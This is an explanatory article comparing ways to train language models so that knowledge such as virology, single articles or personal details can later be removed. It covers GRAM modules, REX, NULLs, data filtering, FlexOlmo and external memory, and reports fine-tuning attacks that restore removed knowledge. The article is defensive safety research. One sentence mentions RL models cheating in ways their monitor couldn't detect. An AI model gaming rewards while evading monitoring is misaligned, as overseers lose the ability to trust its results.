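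To test whether the biology knowledge was gone or only hidden, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. A model from which RMU had removed biology after training needed 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The model trained with Selective Gradient Masking needed 350 steps, or 92 million tokens. The strictly filtered model also needed 350 steps, and the weakly filtered one needed 325. Some of this resistance could come from the Selective Gradient Masking model being slightly worse in general, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match it. Selective Gradient Masking then did about as well as the weak filter, but its loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that the method had hidden some of the knowledge rather than erased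 it.

The method has a serious weakness if the developer also wants to offer the full model to vetted biologists. Even before ablation, an ordinary model could match the main version's performance on biology with 85 per cent less compute. Only 64 neurons and one attention head per layer were reserved for biology, and no other weights could learn from articles labelled as biology. Loosening the restrictions and reserving 256 neurons cut this compute penalty to 30 per cent. Ablation then raised it to 88 per cent, so it still removed most of the knowledge.

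### How GRAM works

Roland and colleagues designed their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), to produce good models with and without each capability. Every MLP layer has a large core MLP, which is always on, and a small auxiliary module for each restricted domain. Each module is just a block of extra neurons. The layer adds up the outputs of whatever is switched on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

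Here $E_1$ is the core MLP, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. A developer who wants a model with virology but without cybersecurity sets $m_i$ to 1 for the virology module and 0 for the cybersecurity module.

The label of each training batch determines what is on and what may learn. "Core weights" here means everything outside the modules, including attention:

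| Batch | Switched on | Updated |
|---|---|---|
| General text | core; with probability $p_{\text{cr}}$ also one random module | everything that is on |
| Virology text | core and virology module | virology module always; core weights with probability $p_{\text{as}}$ |

Because the core helps predict virology text, the module only has to learn what the core can't already predict. A low $p_{\text{as}}$ keeps virology out of the core, while a high one lets the core learn the general language and science in virology papers, but also more of the virology.

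During training on general text, a random module is occasionally activated, with probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, so that the core learns to work both with and without an active module. If general text never passed through the modules, the core would learn to work only without them, and switching on the virology module would worsen answers about everything else.

The core and each module also have separate optimisers, which turn gradients into weight changes during training. Common optimisers add momentum from earlier steps, so a shared one could keep changing a weight after its gradient became zero.

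### The compute ratio

Loss is hard to compare across subjects and model sizes, because the last small improvements take most of the training. Roland and colleagues therefore convert it into a compute ratio: the share of a baseline model's training run needed to reach the same loss. The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data. They fit a curve $L(s)$ to its loss after $s$ training steps and invert the curve. For a model with loss $\ell$, the ratio is

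$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology papers after $s$ steps is $L(s) = 10\,s^{-0.1}$, ending at 3.98. A GRAM model without its virology module has a loss of 4.27, which the baseline reached after about 5,000 steps, so its compute ratio is 0.5. Its loss is only 7 per cent higher than the baseline's final loss, but the baseline needed the second half of its training run to get from 4.27 to 3.98.

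A good method has a ratio near 1 on everything the model should keep. On removed subjects, the realistic target is the ratio of the retrained model, which is trained on filtered data. This target is above the ideal of zero because even a model that never saw a virology paper learns grammar, chemistry and some biology from other text.

### Switching story topics on and off

The smallest GRAM model has about 26 million weights and was trained on two million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four of the topics each had their own module, and the other 44 formed the general text. Roland and colleagues compared this model with five separately trained models. One was trained only on the general text, and the other four were each trained on the general text plus one of the special topics.

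They also tested two alternatives that need only one pretraining run. One uses low-rank adapters, a standard way to fine-tune cheaply. The developer trains a model on general text, freezes each weight matrix $W$, and adds a product $BA$ of two much thinner matrices, which are the only part that learns from the special topic. Leaving out $BA$ removes the topic. The other alternative, MaxEnt, is a post-hoc method that teaches a model to spread its predictions evenly over all words when it reads target text. These are the compute ratios, averaged over the versions of each model:

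| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM comes within 0.02 of filtering in every column. The adapters' low scores on removed topics overstate how well they removed those topics, since those models were also worse at general stories. After MaxEnt, fine-tuning on 128 sequences from each removed topic restored almost all of the removed capability.

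One test story began with a boy named Samuel waking to a whirring sound outside his home. With the module for alien encounters on, the model had him find a small glowing alien in the yard. When the module was off, the model still told a coherent story, but Samuel saw tiny silver robots working in the fields instead.

In the story models, raising $p_{\text{as}}$ from 0 to 1 improved the ratio on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, and to 0.97 after fine-tuning. A core that learns freely from the special topics therefore keeps most of what it learned when the developer deletes the modules.

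Without random activation ($p_{\text{cr}} = 0$), the ratio on general stories was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on. At $p_{\text{cr}} = 1$, the core had never processed general text without an active module, and the ratio was 0.79 with all modules off. Values of $p_{\text{cr}}$ between 0.4 and 0.8 gave a ratio of about 0.93 whether all modules were off or one was on.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

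The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and realistic data. The general text was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Each of four restricted domains added about 40 million tokens: papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and programs in Lisp. Lisp isn't dangerous, but it is rare enough to stand in for a company's private code. The general text included other papers in the same format, so that a model without the virology module wouldn't do badly just because it had never seen an academic paper.

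Each module was a tenth as wide as the core MLP and had 49 million weights. GRAM closely matched five separately filtered models on general text and on both retained and removed domains, using a fifth of their total training compute. With its module on, virology had a compute ratio of about 0.98. In example sentences, deleting a module mainly raised the loss on specialist words such as "viral" or "fission" and did not change it on ordinary words. The virology module can also run at partial strength. As Roland and colleagues scaled its output from zero to full, the virology score rose steadily and general performance stayed flat.

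In the relearning test, the attacker fine-tuned on 512 sequences from a removed domain, about 1.3 per cent of that domain's training text, for up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while most of what MaxEnt had removed came back. All of these scores measure how well a model predicts research papers, which is a reasonable sign of what it knows. Nobody tested whether the model could help someone carry out a dangerous experiment, though a model of this size probably couldn't.

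Low-rank adapters did about as well as GRAM in this experiment. A small adapter has enough capacity for only 40 million tokens per domain, each seen once, but Roland and colleagues caution that it may fall behind when there is more to learn. They also swapped the components in models with 100 million weights, training adapters by GRAM's procedure and extra neurons by fine-tuning. The results depended on the training procedure and hardly at all on the type of component.

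GRAM did better than the adapters when several capabilities were on together. Its virology score was the same with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, whereas the adapters got worse in every category when all four were active. Because the four modules can be turned on in any combination, one training run gives 16 versions of a model, while filtering would need 16 runs. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why the modules combine better.

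### When half the labels are missing

Nobody can correctly label every document in a web-scale dataset. Shilov and colleagues describe a classifier that finds 98 per cent of hazardous biology text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless, and filtering with it removes over 8 per cent of the training data.

Roland and colleagues studied this problem by training models with 400 million weights on text with half the labels hidden. Filtering and the adapters treated unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM switched on every module for it and updated all the weights. With all modules deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. On general text, the ratio was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for the other two methods.

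This is the strongest argument for modules over filtering, but the experiment has limits. The researchers had to shrink each module to 1.25 per cent of the baseline MLP's width to get good performance, and they report results only with all modules off, so it isn't clear how good the model would be at virology with its module on. They also removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as informal discussions or unusual terminology. A module trained on research papers might capture less of such text.

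### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues propose an effect they call absorption to explain why unlabelled virology text would train the virology module rather than the core. Labelled text first trains the module to predict virology. The module then also helps to predict unlabelled virology text, which reduces the error that would otherwise train the core to learn the same thing.

A small example with invented numbers shows the idea. As in the toy model of sinks, let $a$ be what the core contributes to predicting a virology term and $b$ what the module contributes, so that the error is $e = 1 - a - b$. Labelled text adds a quarter of the error to $b$ only. Unlabelled text adds a quarter of the error to both. If the two kinds alternate, starting with a labelled text, the first round goes as follows:

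| Text | Error before | $a$ after | $b$ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Unlabelled | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.44 |

The error is now 0.375, and each further round shrinks it by the same factor. In the long run, $a$ reaches 0.3 and $b$ reaches 0.7. Deleting the module therefore removes 70 per cent of the knowledge, although half the text had no label. With filtering there is no module, so the core reduces the whole error by itself and ends up at 1.

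The example gives core and module equal updates on unlabelled text, which leaves out part of the effect. Shilov and colleagues measured these updates in their bilingual model after training it with correct labels. They ran Spanish stories through it without masking and recorded the size of the gradients relative to the weights. The reserved weights received much larger relative updates from Spanish than the other weights did, and much larger ones than they received from English. This supports absorption, but the other weights also had sizeable gradients from Spanish, only slightly smaller than those from English. The size of the updates alone can't explain why so little Spanish leaked into the other weights, and their direction probably matters too.

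Absorption can also spread to related words. Cloud and colleagues trained a model in which the token "California" could affect only one entry of the internal vectors in most layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. This helps when the labels miss part of a dangerous subject, but it could put harmless knowledge in a module that the developer later deletes.

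*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended the technique to reinforcement learning, where deleting the reserved neurons also removed kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect.

### Larger models and more modules

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with about 20 tokens of general text per weight. Text from the restricted domains always added 1 per cent to this. At each size, they compared a version of GRAM that kept virology as its only restricted domain with a model trained on general text and virology.

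GRAM and the adapters stayed close to filtering throughout. With all three methods, the compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew. The researchers suspect that a small model learns mostly general language from any text, so it loses little when it never sees a particular domain. A large model learns more that is specific to the domain, and general text can't replace that.

Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models are still better at the removed capabilities in absolute terms. The ratio can fall even so, because it compares each model with a baseline of the same size. If a certain level of knowledge is dangerous, a large model might still exceed it after its module is deleted.

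Larger models also recovered less in the relearning test, but the attacker had the same 512 sequences for every model size. Based on the published token counts, those sequences amount to about a fifth of a domain's training text for the smallest model and about 0.2 per cent for the largest. Larger models would presumably recover more if the attacker's data grew with model size.

The evidence is also weaker for the largest models. Results up to 800 million weights are averages over three runs, but those at 2 and 5 billion each come from a single run. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology with the module on, which seems to be due to a change in the training code. Large batches don't fit in memory, so the code adds up gradients from several small batches before each update. In the smaller runs, the way it did this apparently diluted the modules' gradients with gradients from general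 text. The researchers had compensated by showing the model restricted text three or four times as often. The 5-billion run used better code but kept the extra repetitions, so the module learned more than intended. A check with 200 million weights supports this explanation. The better code alone raised the ratio on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and left removal unchanged.

To test more modules, Roland and colleagues returned to the children's stories and increased the number of special topics from 4 to 20. These topics always made up a fifth of the training text, so each had less text as their number grew. The compute ratio stayed at about 0.88 on general stories and 0.89 to 0.91 on retained topics. On removed topics, it rose with the number of modules, ranging from 0.65 to 0.74 before fine-tuning and from 0.71 to 0.84 after. With 20 topics, the ratio on a removed topic was fairly close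 to that on a retained one once an attacker had fine-tuned the model. Some of this closeness is unavoidable because children's stories have so much in common.

### Moving knowledge out of a model that is already trained

GRAM requires a new pretraining run. Anthropic, whose researchers collaborated on it, hadn't applied it to its production models as of July 2026. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026) describes REX, which instead starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model and moves hazardous knowledge into new, removable experts. In each layer, a small scoring component chooses which experts process each token (eight in the models tested).

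REX works as follows:

1. Count how often each expert is active on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference, and weaken the originals to between 30 and 70 per cent of their strength.
2. Continue training. General text can use and update only the original experts, and hazardous text can update only the copies. Extra loss terms teach the scoring component to send hazardous text to the copies.
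3. Delete the copies and apply a light round of RMU to what remains.
4. Reattach the copies, fine-tune the whole model as an assistant, and delete them again before publishing it.

In four of the six main experiments, the copies didn't change during the second step, so they kept the knowledge they had started with. The weakened originals lost some of their knowledge through training on general text.

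The researchers applied REX to three open models with 26 to 35 billion weights or similar designs: Qwen3.5, Intern-S2 and Gemma 4. They measured hazardous biology knowledge with the multiple-choice questions of WMDP, on which guessing gives 25 per cent. The fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of general instructions:

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
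| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| RMU only, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Full REX (fine-tuned with copies attached, then deleted) | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Deleting the copies alone leaves most of the hazardous knowledge in place, so REX isolates that knowledge much less cleanly than its name suggests. RMU does most of the initial removal, and the copies matter more during fine-tuning. With RMU alone, fine-tuning restored nearly all the knowledge, even though the data contained no life-science material. When the copies were attached, training that touched on the hazardous subject presumably changed mainly the copies, which the developer then deleted.

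The copies hold knowledge specific to the target. Deleting them from Intern-S2 left its score at 64.3 per cent, compared with 78.9 per cent after deleting the same number of random experts. With the copies attached after fine-tuning, Qwen3.5 scored 81.7 per cent, so vetted users would get a model nearly as knowledgeable as the original. Full REX reduced the same model's score on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from 57.6 to 27.3 per cent, close to the score expected from guessing.

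The side effects were noticeable, mostly in biology and health. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen3.5 model's MMLU score fell from 82.4 to 77.2 per cent. Ten subjects in biology and health make up 15 per cent of the exam's questions, but they accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the decline across the three models.

Full REX also depends on the developer doing the fine-tuning. People who download the public model don't have the copies, so they can't attach them during further training. The closest comparison is the version that the researchers fine-tuned after deleting the copies, which regained between half and two thirds of the accuracy it had lost. Someone who fine-tuned the public model on virology papers would probably recover more.

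## Choosing between masks and modules

NULLs and GRAM both train a model so that some of its knowledge ends up in parts a developer can switch off. They cut up the training data at very different scales, though, and most of their other differences follow from that:

| | NULLs | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer removes | one source, such as an article or a cluster of documents | one capability, such as virology |
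| Units in one model | about 6 million articles, or 5,001 clusters | 4 domains, or up to 20 story topics |
| Neurons per unit | 100 sinks per layer, each in the masks of about 75,000 articles | 640 per layer in the 800-million model (49 million weights), reserved for one domain |
| Labels | an identifier for every document, such as its title | a domain label, though half may be missing |
| Text that updates the shared weights | all of it | general text and a chosen share of restricted text |
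| A fact found in several places | stays if another source states it | goes if only that domain's text states it |
| Several units on together | untested | works with all four modules |
| Attacks tested | optimised prompts and fine-tuning, on the Harry Potter model only | fine-tuning on 512 sequences, at seven model sizes |
| Model sizes | 1 billion weights | 26 million to 5 billion weights |

No published experiment seems to test masks and modules on the same data. The existing scores can't substitute for such an experiment, because the truth ratio compares possible answers to one question, while the compute ratio depends on the average loss over a whole collection of text.

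The truth ratio and the compute ratio can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose an article has 760 tokens, ten of which spell out names that appear nowhere else. Switching off the article's sinks makes each of those ten tokens 150 times less likely and changes nothing else. The truth ratio for the names also falls by a factor of 150, so the removal looks complete. But the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and the logarithm of 150 is about 5, so the average loss on the article rises by only $10 \times 5 / 760 \approx 0.07$. With the learning curve from the earlier compute-ratio example, which ended at a loss of 3.98, this lowers the compute ratio, GRAM's measure, only from 1 to 0.85, which would suggest a poor removal.

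A fair comparison of masks and modules would take little compute. Researchers could use English Wikipedia with the biology labelled, as Shilov and colleagues did with 254-million-weight models, and give biology one mask in a NULLs model and one module in a GRAM model. They could then compare both with a model retrained without biology, measuring how well each answers questions, its loss, and how quickly it relearns biology.

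### Who may update the shared weights

NULLs and GRAM differ mainly in what the shared weights may learn from text that someone may later want removed. In NULLs, every document updates the shared neurons, and interference from other documents is supposed to erase its details from them. In GRAM, restricted text updates the shared core only some of the time.

Ghosal and colleagues argue that a model needs to learn from all its sources jointly. If any of six million articles might have to be removed, no text can safely be treated as general, so a rule that kept removable text out of the shared neurons would leave those neurons with no training data. Roland and colleagues also found that too little sharing hurts performance when they tested DEMix, an older design in which each domain has its own MLP and no MLP serves every domain. On the children's stories, DEMix had a compute ratio of only 0.25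 on general stories and 0.18 on retained topics, compared with 0.94 and 0.95 for GRAM. Each DEMix module had to learn basic language from its own small share of the data. Sharing also helped within GRAM, where letting restricted stories always update the core raised the ratio on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97.

The reason to limit the updates is that interference isn't guaranteed to erase a detail from the shared neurons. It may leave part of the detail there, and the developer can find out only by testing. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026), which describes a search model with removable weights, argues that as long as the data to be removed can update the shared weights, the model may still depend on that data after the removal. In that design, the shared weights learn only from data the developer intends to keep, with the removable weights turned off during that training.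 Some layers at the model's output also keep running averages of the data they process. These averages can change without any gradient, but they don't affect the vectors that the search uses.

GRAM doesn't offer such a guarantee either. In its main experiments, the core learns from half of the virology batches. Even if the core learned from none of them, its updates would still depend slightly on what the modules had learned, because training sometimes switches one on during general text.

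The core in the 800-million-weight model probably learned from more virology text than an ordinary model would have. Roland and colleagues showed the model virology text three times as often as they showed it to the baseline and let half of those batches update the core, so the core received about one and a half virology updates for each one in the baseline. Yet deleting the module removed virology about as well as filtering did. Limiting core updates probably worked because the module received twice as many updates as the core and learned the material first, leaving less error for the core to correct. It can't have worked by keeping virology away from the core. Ghosal and colleagues give a similar explanation for sinks. Both designs rely on the removable part learning faster or forgetting less than the shared part, and GRAM adds a setting that controls the size of that advantage.

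### A domain is hard for masks

Interference from millions of articles that don't mention a whistleblower's name erases it from the shared neurons. Knowledge of virology is more likely to stay there because most documents on the subject reinforce each other. One paper explains how a virus enters a cell, another relies on the same mechanism, and a news report on vaccines describes it again. If each paper is its own source, disabling all of those sources removes what is unique to each paper and leaves much of what they have in common.

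The closest evidence comes from GRAM's story models, where each topic had about 42,000 stories. When every restricted story could update the core, as every document can in NULLs, the core kept most of what it had learned about the removed topics. NULLs might fail in the same way, but this result doesn't show that they would, because they use sinks rather than modules.

A developer could instead give all virology text one mask, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books, but the grouping would have to be nearly complete. In the toy model of shared neurons and sinks, the shared neurons retain 0.07 of a line that appears in 100 documents if all 100 form one source. They retain about 0.4 if ten of the documents belong to other sources, and about 0.75 if fifty do. The documents from other sources don't activate the virology sinks, so their error stays high and training on them keeps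 storing the line in the shared neurons.

GRAM handles missed documents better than NULLs, because its virology module can absorb part of what the model learns from an unlabelled paper. Absorption doesn't help, however, when a classifier has wrongly marked a document as general. NULLs have no rule for unlabelled text, since every document has its own mask, whether or not the grouping is right.

### An article is hard for modules

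GRAM has the opposite problem with small units. In the 800-million-weight model, a module with one neuron per layer would have about 77,000 weights. Six million such modules would have 460 billion weights, more than 500 times the size of the model. NULLs avoid this by letting articles share sinks.

There is also too little text about a single fact to train a module. GRAM's virology module was trained on 40 million tokens, whereas an average Wikipedia article has about 760. In the story experiments, the gap between retained and removed topics already narrowed when the same amount of text was split among 20 modules instead of 4.

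The update rule also causes a problem when every article has its own module, because all text is then restricted. If the core can't learn from any restricted text, the model never learns to write. Letting the core learn from all of it amounts to using NULLs' rule, but with separate neurons that require far more weights.

### Three requests

If each article is a source, NULLs work well when a publisher withdraws one article. The developer stops applying the article's mask, nothing else in the model changes, and facts that other newspapers also reported remain available. Before making the weights public, the developer has to zero the article's sinks, which also zeroes a little over 1 per cent of every other article's sinks. Syndicated copies on other sites have different masks, so the developer has to find those copies too. Comparing the model's answers with the mask on and off might also show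 how much the article contributed, which could matter in a dispute over licence fees. Ghosal and colleagues suggest this use but haven't tested whether the measurements are reliable.

GRAM's modules are too large for withdrawing a single article. Deleting a news module would remove the reporting of every publisher in it. A large publisher could have its own module, but withdrawing one article would still require deleting all of that publisher's articles or retraining the module without that one.

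Removing a person's private details is harder when they appear on forty pages. With NULLs, the developer has to find the pages and disable forty masks, which also removes any other information found only on those pages. The details may still survive, since in the toy model about 0.7 of a line that appears in forty separate sources ends up in the shared neurons. This would be a failure rather than harmless shared knowledge, because a model retrained without the pages wouldn't have learned the person's phone number.

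Putting all forty pages in one source would have prevented most of the leak, but nobody knew before training that this person would ask. A GRAM developer could plan for contact details in general by detecting phone numbers and home addresses in the training data and training one module on the passages that contain them. Deleting that module would remove everyone's details. LACUNA shows that a developer can steer such data into chosen weights, though the researchers had invented the people and knew exactly which text concerned them. As a stopgap, a company that runs the model on its own servers can block any output that contains this person's phone number.

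The third request comes from a developer who wants no virology in a public release. GRAM is the better choice here. The developer trains one model, deletes the virology module from the public copy, and keeps the full version on its own servers. In a blog post on GRAM, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues give the example of a vetted biosecurity lab that gets a model with advanced virology knowledge while everyone else gets the same model without it.

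NULLs would do badly with one mask per paper. Permanently deleting a few hundred articles uses up nearly the whole sink pool, and virology has thousands of papers. The developer would destroy the details of every other subject and still publish the shared neurons that hold the basics of virology. One large mask for the whole domain would make more sense, but nobody has tested a source of that kind.

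Deleting the module doesn't by itself make the release safe, since a large model may still contain a dangerous amount of knowledge. Roland and colleagues also ask whether virology is so closely tied to general biology that no method can separate the two. If so, even perfect filtering would remove too little or too much.

Many developers will face all three requests. Nothing obvious prevents them from putting a few modules and a pool of sinks in the same model. Text from a virology paper would then activate both the virology module and the paper's own sinks. It is not known whether the two mechanisms would interfere with each other.

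### Filtering the data

If a developer will never need virology in any version of the model, leaving the subject out of the training data is simpler. Filtering needs no new architecture, and text that the filter catches can't affect any weight. However, the model will still train on any virology text that the filter misses.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. The researchers found no significant loss on general knowledge, code or prose, but they didn't test whether fine-tuning brings the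 hazardous knowledge back.

They also found that a classifier's test score can be misleading. Of the methods they compared, a large model prompted with a description of the harmful content did best on artificial test documents. The classifier they eventually used needed less compute. Adding the large model as a second step made the filter worse, and the trained model's score on the hazardous questions rose slightly. This was probably because real web pages differed too much from the test documents. GRAM also needs a classifier, so it has part of the same problem.

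### One expert per data owner

Some owners won't hand over their data at all. A hospital may be willing to contribute to a model only if its records never leave the building and it can withdraw later. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a mixture-of-experts model for such cases. It works as follows:

1. The developer trains a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public text and gives each owner a copy.
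2. The owner duplicates the model's MLPs and trains only the duplicate, called an expert, on private data. The original MLPs and the attention layers stay frozen, but they run alongside the expert, so it learns to work with them.
3. The owner also trains a vector that describes which tokens suit the expert. It starts out as the average embedding of some of the owner's documents.
4. The developer adds all the experts to the public model. In each layer, a router compares the token with every expert's vector and uses the four that fit best.

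An owner withdraws their data by having the developer delete the expert and its vector. The private data never updated the frozen weights, so this approach provides the strict separation that NULLs and GRAM do not. The guarantee covers only the owner's copy, so if a newspaper's articles are also in the public text, the public model has still learned from them.

Shi and colleagues simulated seven data owners, who held news, code, Reddit posts and other data. The combined model averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected other tasks.

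A smaller test with three private collections compared FlexOlmo with a mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together. With the same compute, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 and the joint model 46.3, but the joint model reached 51.5 when it had twice the compute and saw all the data. Training the modules separately therefore reduced performance moderately. The reduction would probably have been much larger if the public model hadn't already learned general language from a trillion tokens, so this result doesn't refute Ghosal and colleagues' argument for joint learning.

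An expert can also reveal its training data. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and sampled ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation closely matched the original. The rate was 1.6 per cent for a model trained on the public text and then only on that collection, 0.7 per cent for FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert, and 0.1 per cent for the public model, which had never seen the documents. Even 0.7 per cent would be too much for medical records, and the researchers recommend training with formal privacy guarantees for sensitive data.

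FlexOlmo suits cases with a few large data owners. Each expert has about 4.3 billion weights and was trained on 50 billion tokens, so an individual author couldn't have their own expert.

### Facts outside the weights

The person whose details appear on forty pages might be best served by a model that keeps facts in a database. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model. Each fact in its database has three parts, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769. A separate language model with 8 billion weights marks these facts throughout the training text, and the researchers collected 54.6 million of them from Wikipedia. During training, the main model learns to write the query "Napoleon, birth date" and to continue the text once the answer appears. The loss excludes the answer, so the model is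 not directly rewarded for memorising it. To remove a fact, the developer deletes its entry from the database.

*TOFU* uses data about invented authors. Deleting the entries for 5 per cent of that data gave a model that a statistical test couldn't distinguish from one trained without the deleted authors, and the model lost nothing else. For the forty pages, the developer could delete every entry under the person's name without finding the pages or losing their other content.

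But the weights still hold some facts. The largest model trained from scratch in this way, with 382 million weights, correctly completed 58.1 per cent of a set of short factual statements with its database and 38.5 per cent without it, while an ordinary model of the same size completed 52 per cent. Some of the 38.5 per cent will be good guesses, but probably not all. When the model wrote biographies without the database, 12.8 per cent of its statements were correct, only slightly below the ordinary model's 14 per cent. Such small models know so little about most people that this test can't show whether the database kept facts out of the weights. The model that marks the facts can also miss a fact on one of the forty pages, in which case the weights are trained on it in the usual way.

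Some private details, such as a story about someone's illness, don't fit into three parts either. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores short passages of free text instead, each linked to the document it came from. The model searches with an internal vector, so it doesn't have to write a query. The database has about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, or 2.2 billion with educational web pages added. With the links, a developer could delete everything from one withdrawn article as easily as a NULLs developer disables a mask. But one person's address may have forty entries, and the developer would have to find them all to remove it.

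With the database, a model with only 360 million weights answered short factual questions about as well as GPT-4o mini, an older commercial model. External memory therefore looks attractive when most of what must be removable is names, dates and similar details. It is much less suited to virology, because deleting passages doesn't remove the ability to reason about an experiment.

The memory blocks designed by Pouransari and colleagues are a compromise between a database and a module. They consist of weights, so they can hold more than short statements, and each belongs to one cluster of web pages. Their main purpose is to save space on phones, which can keep a small model in fast memory and fetch only the block a question needs. When a 1.4-billion-weight model was given memories about a tenth of its size, its accuracy on the atomic numbers of the elements that web pages mention least rose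 from 17 to 83 per cent. The researchers point out that a developer could delete a block, or publish the small model and keep certain blocks private. However, as in NULLs, every document can train the shared weights.

All these designs have to be in place before or during training. A developer who is asked to remove a fact from a finished model without one can only search for the knowledge in the model, block it in the output, or retrain.
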